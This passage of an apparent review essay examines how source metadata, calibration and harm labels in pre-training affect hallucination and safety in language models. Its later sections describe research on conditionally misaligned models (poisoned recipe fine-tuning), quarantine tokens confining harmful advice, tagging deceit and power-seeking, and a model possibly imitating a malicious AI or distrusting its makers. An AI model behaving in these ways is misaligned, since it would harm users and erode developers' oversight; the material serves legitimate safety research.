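This error measure can penalise a correct detail that the article omits. Still, on 200 continuations it had a correlation of −0.77 with an expert's judgements of factual accuracy, so lower error tended to go with higher accuracy. The correlation was weaker, −0.46, when the researchers combined the expert's judgements with those of two ordinary annotators.

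For a model with 530 billion parameters, the error fell from 33.3% to 14.5%. This drop does not measure the effect of TopicPrefix alone, because the result also depended on the new training objective and a new way of choosing words, which reduces randomness as a sentence goes on. Having the original model always choose the most likely word, with no other change, cut the error to 20.9%, about two thirds of the full reduction, but made the text very repetitive.

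Lee and colleagues' results also show the opposite trend from the early TruthfulQA scores. As models grew from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, named-entity error fell from 63.7% to 33.3%. Bigger models had learned more facts, even if they had learned more misconceptions too. Since the two kinds of error can move in opposite directions, a gain on TruthfulQA isn't enough to show that hallucination has fallen generally.

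Naming a source in plain English is the easiest alternative to metadata conditioning, because it needs no special training. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions for existing models. They then measured the share of each response's 25-character sequences that appear verbatim in Wikipedia. Wikipedia pages score 99.9% on this measure, and assorted other documents score about 17%.

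In a manual check of 200 responses, 21 of the 100 that scored below 50% for quoting contained a hallucination, compared with 9 of the 100 that scored higher. The quoting itself may not have prevented errors, because well-known facts appear in many documents and so are probably easier both to quote and to get right.

The researchers asked ChatGPT for an answer and then an explanation, and measured quoting in the explanation. Several prompts named Wikipedia, with quite different results:

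| Addition to the question | Quoting, Natural Questions | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| "Based on evidence from Wikipedia:" | 32.8 | 34.0 | 77.3 |
| Claim to be an expert Wikipedia editor | 33.0 | 30.2 | 73.2 |
| Claim to have found a direct quote on Wikipedia | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |

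The best wording improved accuracy by one or two points. Claiming to have found a quote made the explanations slightly closer to Wikipedia but the answers 5 to 8 points less accurate, so more quoting doesn't guarantee a better answer. Weller and colleagues found larger benefits for some other models, and bigger models generally responded better. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) goes further by training models to quote, so a user can at least check the words against a trusted text.

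Accuracy on TriviaQA varied by almost 9 points across the four additions, even though they all name the same source. KoCo's two official prefixes differed by 2.5 points, and that gap may also be due more to the wording than to any difference in reliability between FAQs and documentation.

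## Facts the model never learned, and how confident it should be

TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, but an obscure person's birthday may appear in one obituary or nowhere at all. A metadata prefix can't supply a missing date, because it only reweights what the model has already learned and a label such as "encyclopedia" is the same for every biography. A label can supply the fact only if it contains it, as a full web address sometimes does.

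### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and Vempala's bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, ties a calibrated base model's errors on such facts to the share that appear only once in training. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and to the answer "I don't know". They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, so no pattern can help. Each of the $N$ training examples gives either that answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the share of examples that answer a question no other example answers. With at least 99% probability,

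$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the chance of a wrong answer when questions come up as often as they do in training, and $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often responses that the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$ occur in the training text and how often they occur in the model's output.

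Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is 0.005, and the third is 0.015. Subtracting both from the singleton rate leaves 0.18, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would err about 20% of the time on this corpus, so the bound is close to the best possible.

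The singleton rate estimates how many facts are missing from the corpus altogether. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday. A new question is in nearly the same position as the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The unavoidable errors are in the answers to these questions, so a model could memorise every birthday that appears once and still reach the bound.

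A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer, but it is then no longer calibrated. If the training text gives a date 90% of the time and the model always replies "I don't know", $\delta$ is 0.9 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since a system could answer from a database and otherwise say it doesn't know.

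The theorem covers any training algorithm, including one that uses metadata. It implies much less about facts that appear many times, and models also get many of those wrong. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. The error rate, which counts both invented and omitted authors, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. In a multiple-choice version, the models recognised authors they had failed to name, so Zhong and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to poor recall rather than missing knowledge. But recognition is easier than recall, since a model can pick a name that fits the paper's field or period. Hu and colleagues also found errors on facts that models knew when asked separately. Metadata is more likely to help with errors like these, either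 by improving how the model stores facts during training or by making the prompt resemble the page where it learned the fact.

### A separate bound for each source

Kalai and colleagues do not prove that the bound also applies to a model's predictions for one source, such as an encyclopedia. The argument here is an inference from the published theorems. The closest result is a corollary in the 2023 paper that gives each type of fact its own bound, but sources differ from types of fact because the same birthday can appear in several sources.

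A birthday that appears once in the encyclopedia and three times in newspapers isn't unknown to the model. The relevant rate for a source $s$ with $N_s$ statements is therefore

$$\mathrm{sr}_s=\frac{\text{statements in } s \text{ whose fact appears nowhere else in the corpus}}{N_s}$$

Removing a random statement from that source gives the same estimate of missing facts as before. The 100 million birthdays might divide like this:

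| Source | Statements | Only mention in the corpus | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 40 million | 2 million | 5% |
| Obituaries | 60 million | 18 million | 30% |
| Both | 100 million | 20 million | 20% |

The overall rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by the size of each source. Labels can show where the unavoidable errors occur, but they can't lower the average over the same mix of questions. The encyclopedia's 5% applies only to the kind of people who have encyclopedia entries. Putting the encyclopedia's label before a question about someone who has only an obituary doesn't add any information about that person's birthday.

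The bound for one source also requires the model to be calibrated on that source. Labels should help with this, because they let training correct the model's confidence for each source separately. But the bound is useless for small sources. With 10,000 statements, the third term of the formula is 0.90, which would put the bound in this example below zero, and many web domains have fewer statements than that.

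Even where the bound applies, it concerns only agreement with the source. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a "fact" in this theory is anything the distribution of documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it states something absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a model that predicts seven years of bad luck when given a joke forum's label isn't hallucinating.

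### What the author knew

Leo Gao (not the Gao of the MeCo paper) attributes fabrication to a difference between the information authors have and the information models have. His Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) discusses behaviour cloning, or training a model to imitate human examples as closely as possible. For example, a biographer checks a record and writes the date without hedging, and the model is trained on that confident sentence without access to the record. As with a hidden source, the model averages over everything the author might have known. Sampling from that average is equivalent to guessing what the author knew and then writing as though the guess were knowledge. Conversely, a model with more information than the author can imitate the author's ignorance.

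This is compatible with the claim that base models are calibrated. A model that was never trained on a person's birthday can correctly spread its probability over 365 dates and still give a single date without hedging each time it answers. Its uncertainty shows only when someone repeats the question and gets a different date, as happened when Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can treat its own guess as evidence. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, each of which is followed by a prize. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with probability 1, although the correct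 probability is ½. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about hidden causes, while still learning from what happens next.

A model writing a biography could invent a birth date, then continue as if an informed author had supplied it, and may even work out the person's age from it. A metadata prefix may cause a similar mistake. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model conditioned on a goal the user chose can draw false conclusions about hidden facts. In training, text with an encyclopedia label usually came from an author who had looked things up, so the model learned to continue as though someone had, even when a user types the label without looking anything up.

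Metadata can close part of the gap. Divide the author's knowledge into $s$, which the label states, and $k$, which it doesn't:

$$p(x)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_k p(k\mid s)\,p(x\mid s,k)$$

A label supplies $s$, which removes the outer sum, but the model must still infer $k$. If an Irish newspaper reports that "the minister resigned yesterday", a label with the date and country identifies the government and the day, but not what the reporter learned from an interview. More detailed labels leave less to infer, but Leo Gao doubts that developers could ever supply everything an author knew, and the model gives no warning when something is missing.

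### When a reputable label makes things worse

An encyclopedia label could increase fabrication. Suppose, using invented figures, that forum replies to a question about a stranger's birthday give a date 40% of the time and otherwise say that they don't know, while encyclopedia biographies give a date 95% of the time. A calibrated model that hasn't learned the birthday will give a wrong date about 40% of the time under the forum label and about 95% under the encyclopedia label. Its answers under the encyclopedia label will also sound more authoritative, so readers may be less likely to check them.

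Weller and colleagues found that ChatGPT became less accurate when a prompt was presented as coming from an expert Wikipedia editor. That result fits this worry but doesn't test it. A direct test would be to ask the model about people it hasn't learned about, with and without the prefix, and count how often it invents a date.

Developers could use the same mechanism to reduce errors by labelling documents whose authors admit uncertainty. A model given that label would fabricate less because it would answer less often, but it would probably also withhold some correct answers.

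### Learning to speak truthfully

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer a more hopeful argument in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style, and that a model groups these authors into a "truthful persona". The model could then favour the true answer even where no single author is right about everything. They study only falsehoods that appear in the training text and explicitly exclude fabrications.

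Their first experiment used Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions. A probe used the model's internal activity after a TruthfulQA question to predict whether its answer would be true. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. A probe that used only the activity from the instruction before the question did no better than guessing.

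They then fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164, which are about unrelated facts. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions, taken from another benchmark, BIG-bench. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | BIG-bench, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
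| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA, ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to reject the assumption behind a question, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA. On BIG-bench, training on true answers raised the score by only 5.2 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score. Training on false answers lowered it by much more, so there is stronger evidence that untruthfulness carries over to another benchmark than that truthfulness does.

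The last experiment is closer to metadata conditioning. Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations that each began with the name of the "agent" that wrote it. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. Probes predicted truthfulness better in the first version. In that version, the models also gave true answers a higher probability when the named agent was more truthful. Results in the second version varied widely.

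The agent's name works like a source label. If the result carries over to web text, a model will learn a general idea of reliability from labels only when sources that are right about one subject tend to be right about others. That seems roughly true of reference works, but less so of large forums.

### How well base models know their own uncertainty

Even if a model can't avoid gaps in its knowledge, its confidence can show where they are. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by sampling many answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If seven out of ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They call a model semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many questions.

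Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration broke down after post-training with reinforcement learning, and when models reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers think that to be well calibrated, a model must be able to predict roughly how likely each answer is before it starts writing, which is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

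A base model's invented birthdays should therefore be fairly easy to detect, since repeated samples would give many different dates. It is unclear whether this remains true under a metadata prefix. Nakkiran and colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones, and compared different styles of answer, but they did not compare source labels. Among the metadata studies, Higuchi and colleagues measured calibration only on next tokens in unlabelled grammar texts, and Dhingra and colleagues measured uncertainty about future years without checking it against the outcomes.

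The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives some reason to expect confidence to match accuracy less well with unusual prefixes. It requires the model to fit the kind of text being tested well, not just the corpus as a whole. They assume this holds when such text makes up a reasonable share of pre-training. A real domain with many pages might meet that condition, but an invented address such as factquizmaster.com might not. A simple test with the released MeCo models would be to sample answers to the same questions with a real address, an invented one and none, and compare confidence with accuracy in each case.

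Good calibration also doesn't ensure that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding uncertain answers, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers as well.

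The simulated model gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time. Published results for real models on factual questions are mostly between 70% and 85%. Even at 85%, the model would lose about 28% of its correct answers.

Metadata might improve this separation. Suppose the model that is always 60% confident sees a label that splits its questions into two equal groups, and it answers 90% correctly in one and 30% in the other. If it changes its confidence to 90% in the first group and 30% in the second, it stays perfectly calibrated, and the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one rises from 50% to 81% (counting ties as half). The label helps only if it is related to accuracy, and the model still can't tell which answers within each group are wrong.

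### Training against likely falsehoods

Developers can also train on correct facts directly. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus describes brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, the model may learn to say "red" for both. Their method first finds the wrong answers that a model considers most likely, then trains it to prefer the correct answer from a database. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a^+$ and likely wrong answer $a^-$, the loss is

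$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid q)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid q)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid q)}\right)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term rewards the model for raising the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one, and $\beta$ controls its strength. The second term is the ordinary next-token loss on the correct fact. Liu and colleagues used this loss in continued pre-training because they found that models are harder to teach new facts after post-training.

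The table gives accuracy on PopQA, a test of facts about entities that range from famous to obscure.

| Base model | Before | Ordinary continued pre-training | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Before further training, the smaller Qwen model had the correct answer among its most likely candidates on 31.6% of questions but ranked it first on only 13.1%, so it had learned some facts but ranked wrong answers above them. Ordinary continued pre-training raised the share of questions with the correct answer among the candidates to 60.4%, and PretrainRL raised it to 66.4%. Most of this gain therefore came from training on facts rather than from PretrainRL's penalty for likely falsehoods. The penalty had a larger effect on which answer the model ranked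 first.

These gains are far larger than any from metadata on a test of factual knowledge, but the method needs a database of correct answers, whereas a web address comes with the page. The method also gives no reason to expect the model to invent less about people missing from the database. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, the ranking of correct answers and the probability the model gave them, but not calibration, so a model trained this way could know more facts and still be overconfident about facts it doesn't know.

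## Quality and harm labels and their effect on safety

Labels can also record whether developers want a model to write text like a given passage. If insults in the training text are labelled "bad", a model can learn what insults look like and then write only the kind of text labelled "good". Small models trained this way produce much less harmful output. Experiments with these models provide little evidence about whether labels make models more truthful, because none of them labelled false statements.

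### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each segment $x^i$, a sentence or a line of code. A "good" token came before segments that scored above a threshold, and a "bad" token before the rest. With $c^i$ as the label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\Big[\log p(c^i\mid c^{<i},x^{<i})+\log p(x^i\mid c^{\le i},x^{<i})\Big]$$

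Unlike MeCo, this method keeps the label in the loss, so the model also learns to predict whether the next segment will be good or bad. At inference, the user starts the text with the "good" token.

The researchers tried to reduce offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. They scored offensive language with Detoxify, the classifier later used in MeCo's toxicity test. The average toxicity score over 4,096 sampled texts fell from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011 with labels.

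Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results, so its mistakes could go unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of sentences are offensive and Detoxify detects 90% of them with no false alarms. About 0.5% of the sentences labelled good are still offensive. A model that imitates the sentences labelled good perfectly will write offensive ones at the same rate, and Detoxify will probably miss most of them again.

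Filtering, which removed documents with low average scores and repeated the rest, was the strongest alternative, and it beat the labels on code formatting. But for code and personal information it reduced general ability more than any other method, judging by how far the model's predictions moved from those of a much larger model. Training the model to make bad segments less probable worked well only for offensive language, and giving good segments more weight had little effect. Every method except labelling was beaten by another method on both behaviour and general ability in at least one of the three tasks. However, labelling made the model worse at writing working code.

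Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the labels later in training. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half of training and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. Models that received labels earlier also saw more labelled text, so either the timing or the amount could explain the difference.

The paper lists falsehoods among the things a model shouldn't imitate, but doesn't test them. Falsehoods would be much harder to label, because a scorer can detect an insult or an email address from the sentence alone, while detecting a wrong birthday requires checking the date against another source.

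### A harm tag inside the text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with changes to the training text. They rated web pages for harm and rewrote the moderately harmful ones to explain the risks. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into educational texts about why the behaviour is wrong. They also inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at about 5% of positions in harmful text, chosen at random, and never in safe text.

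The model learns to predict this tag like any other token. For a model that fits the training text perfectly, the probability that the tag comes next after the text $y$ is

$$p(\text{tag}\mid y)=0.05\;p(\text{unsafe}\mid y)$$

The tag's probability can therefore be used to detect harm, which the researchers do in a decoding method called SafeBeam. At each step, SafeBeam extends several candidate continuations and computes how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

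SafeBeam has no fixed limit on harm, so it keeps some candidates even when all of them are harmful. But with a fixed limit, the result would depend partly on a passage's length. In training, a long passage without a tag was almost certainly safe, so 100 untagged tokens should lower an ideal model's odds of "unsafe" by a factor of about 170, regardless of their content. SafeBeam avoids this problem by comparing candidates of the same length.

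The table shows how often 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests. Before this test, the researchers trained the models to follow instructions and refuse such requests, then trained them on school mathematics, because even harmless extra training can undo safety training. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above.

| Pre-training text | Complied with harmful requests |
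|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, perhaps because it had seen too little harmful text to recognise a harmful request. The tags more than halved the remaining failures. The last row probably also includes SafeBeam, so it doesn't show how well the tags would work with ordinary decoding.

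When Maini and colleagues used the tags only in instruction training, the model complied about 30% of the time, and they conclude that tags need to be in pre-training. However, that model had standard pre-training, presumably without the rewritten pages and refusals. If it started at the 38.8% in the first row, late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points, compared with about 12 for early tags. Early tags still removed a larger share of the failures, but much of the gap between 8% and 30% would come from the other changes to the text.

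### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same methods and model size. Three models trained on safe pages at first, then began seeing the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens. A fourth model saw only safe pages. The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers.

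| Stage of testing | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |

The effect of timing therefore persisted after instruction training, and it was clearest after the mathematics training. SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on accurate tag predictions, which take many examples to learn. The one exception was prompts optimised to defeat each model's safeguards, against which SafeBeam worked best with a start at 20% or 60%.

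A later start also meant less safety material in total. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more material didn't consistently make models safer. The study introduced the tags and the rewritten text together, so it doesn't show the best time to introduce labels on their own.

On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model trained with the safety material from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. The difference probably comes from facts in the rewritten pages that the safe pages lacked, rather than from the tags.

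Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of material more closely in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. A separate model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents, judging their content against a written set of values. These comments resemble labels placed after the text, since the model being trained learns to produce them from the preceding text. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pre-training and others only in its last stage, but both groups learned to predict exactly the same tokens.

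In models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, starting the comments early led to closer adherence to the written values and better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The advantage in the dilemmas was about 19 percentage points, up from 4 in a smaller experiment. Late comments worked as well or better for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers. The benefits shrank when post-training did not use the same kind of first-person reflection. Truthfulness also ranked among the highest values of models with early comments, but preferring honesty in a dilemma does not show that a model can answer questions correctly.

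### A separate channel for labels

Other text in a prompt can weaken the effect of a label placed there. Castillo and colleagues built their Mancelle models to keep labels separate from the other text. The models' semantic features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each segment, the input marks some features as present and others as absent, and leaves out the rest.

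The one-way link from the separate network that reads these marks is a form of cross-attention, a connection that lets one network draw on another's output. Write $y_{j,\ell}$ for token $\ell$ of segment $j$, and $f_j$ for that segment's features. The loss over $N$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j,\ell}\log p(y_{j,\ell}\mid y_{<j},y_{j,<\ell},f_{\le j})+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

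The feature-prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$ is the average of $-b_i\log q_i-(1-b_i)\log(1-q_i)$, where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active in the next segment and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the model's predicted probability that it is active. The researchers also spliced passages from the training data together. This made the text harder to predict from its context, so the features were more useful for predicting it.

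The fairest test compares a 412-million-parameter Mancelle model with a 399-million-parameter ordinary model trained on the same data with the same recipe. A judge model rated how strongly each answer expressed a requested concept, from 0 to 2. When an adversary tried to suppress the concept through the model's input, Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with any steering method. The ordinary model doesn't seem to have been given the features as a text prefix in pre-training, so Mancelle's higher scores could come from the labels, the separate channel or both.

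The separation is also incomplete. When a user supplies no features, the model predicts them from the text, so the text can influence the channel indirectly. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might exploit this. Interfering directly with the model's internal activity weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as it weakened other methods.

Labelling a corpus without repeated documents would take about half as much compute as pre-training itself. To reduce the amount of labelling, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter version on 54 billion tokens repeated nearly ten times. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for Pythia, a similar model, and they attribute losses like this to the repetition. The steering tests measured concepts, fluency and instruction-following, so they don't show whether the channel could make answers more accurate.

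### Learning about bad behaviour without adopting it

The forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* makes the most hopeful case for labels. It proposes tagging deceit, power-seeking and similar behaviour throughout the training text, then preventing the model from generating those tags when it is deployed. The model would still learn what deceit is but would never start a passage that it would tag as deceitful. Developers could also monitor the probability of the deceit tag as a warning sign. The classifier that tags the training text would only have to detect deceit by people who weren't trying to fool it, which should be easier than catching a deceptive AI. The post acknowledges that classifiers make mistakes, that skilled users could probably get around the tags, and that a very advanced AI might invent bad behaviour that fits no existing category.

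O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly where the token appears but behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with the token in every system prompt, and tested it without the token.

The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but had not read the documents. On broader tests of bad behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits from the same fine-tuning, such as answering in German, still carried over. The model had therefore learned from the quarantined examples but showed little of their harmful behaviour.

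However, the special token did not fully confine the risky advice, which rose to 51% when the system prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words without the token. The same prompt did not have this effect before the fine-tuning. The method also did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters, and increasing the explanatory documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the results worse. Simply telling the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice worked at least as well overall.

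Even without explicit labels, training can teach a model to behave badly only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The models behaved well on general questions but sometimes gave harmful answers to questions about fishing or the sea. One of the fine-tuned models scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, so this standard truthfulness test did not reveal the problem.

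Both studies give good reason to think that a label restricts when a behaviour appears without removing it, although they used fine-tuning on concentrated bad examples, and labels used in pre-training might confine the behaviour more reliably. This seriously limits the safety benefit, because a user may accidentally recreate the conditions in which the model learned the behaviour. A developer who labels harmful text should test the model with prompts that resemble that text, as well as ordinary prompts.

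### Who the model thinks wrote the document

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider what a very capable model would predict given a document's date and origin. They treat a language model as a predictor of whatever its data-collection process would record. A prompt is then evidence that a certain document exists, and the model infers what kind of world would have produced it. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, as a real article with that title probably would.

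Dates and web addresses would make such requests more precise. Given the address of a research forum and a date in 2030, a model should be less likely to write a parody or a story written today about the future. It might still fail to predict the future properly. An older GPT-3.5 model often, but not consistently, judged news excerpts inauthentic when their dates were later than 2022.

A label is also only an observation, which someone could have faked, and a model that has seen false labels in training will treat other labels as possibly false. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use only genuine metadata throughout training. Invented labels should do less harm when the model is in use if it has learned to predict only its training data. They also suggest inserting metadata at random points in the text, so that developers can have the model predict a passage's source.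 Putting metadata at the start of a document seems to make models worse at inferring sources, and random placement might reduce this problem.

Their greater concern is that a precise request can make an AI the most likely author. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a million pages written by people is as good as the page requested, compared with one in a thousand pages written by AI systems. If AI systems write 0.01% of all pages at the stated date, the chance that an AI wrote the requested page is 9%. If they write 1%, the chance is 91%. The model would then be imitating an AI, possibly a malicious one, even if the user wanted the work of a human expert.

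An earlier date lowers the risk because an AI is less likely to have written the text. But asking for work far beyond what people could do at that date makes unusual explanations for the text more likely. The argument applies to models that only predict text, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well it describes assistants after post-training.

### Whether models will set synthetic text apart

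Developers can also add AI-written documents to the training data that show AI systems behaving well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on such documents, with most other text about AI removed, chose harmful actions in 35% of test scenarios after post-training, compared with 46% for an ordinary model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour on tests very unlike the stories. The forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* described this approvingly as pre-training for safety, but a commenter pointed out that there was no sign that the base model's training had changed.

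Another forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, warns that capable models may recognise these documents as fabrications because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. The post cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn differently from different sources. A model might conclude that its makers had tried to give it a false picture of the world, and come to distrust them. The author presents this as speculation.

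Commenters replied that developers could tell the model the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. They also cited a finding by Slocum and colleagues that disclaimers and the standing of quoted sources mostly made little difference to what a model learned. They argued that a model is unlikely to be aware of its own situation during pre-training, and that by the time it is, the documents will already have influenced it. Training data also already includes synthetic text for many purposes, so a model would have no obvious reason to resent these documents.

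The author agreed that developers should be open with the model, but doubted that the evidence on disclaimers would hold at scale. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in safety pre-training. When claims contradicted basic knowledge, their model also represented them differently from real knowledge, and larger models might do the same with synthetic stories.

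The objection assumes that models can tell synthetic text apart, which is plausible, and that they would then distrust their makers, for which there is no evidence. Slocum and colleagues' result also casts doubt on the hope that labels will improve safety. If models largely ignore a document's stated origin, they may not treat synthetic stories differently, but harm labels may also fail to stop them from absorbing bad behaviour. If they do pay attention to origin, an honest "synthetic" label could weaken the effect of the good examples. Researchers could test this by training models on the same stories with and without the label, then comparing their behaviour and what they say about their developers.
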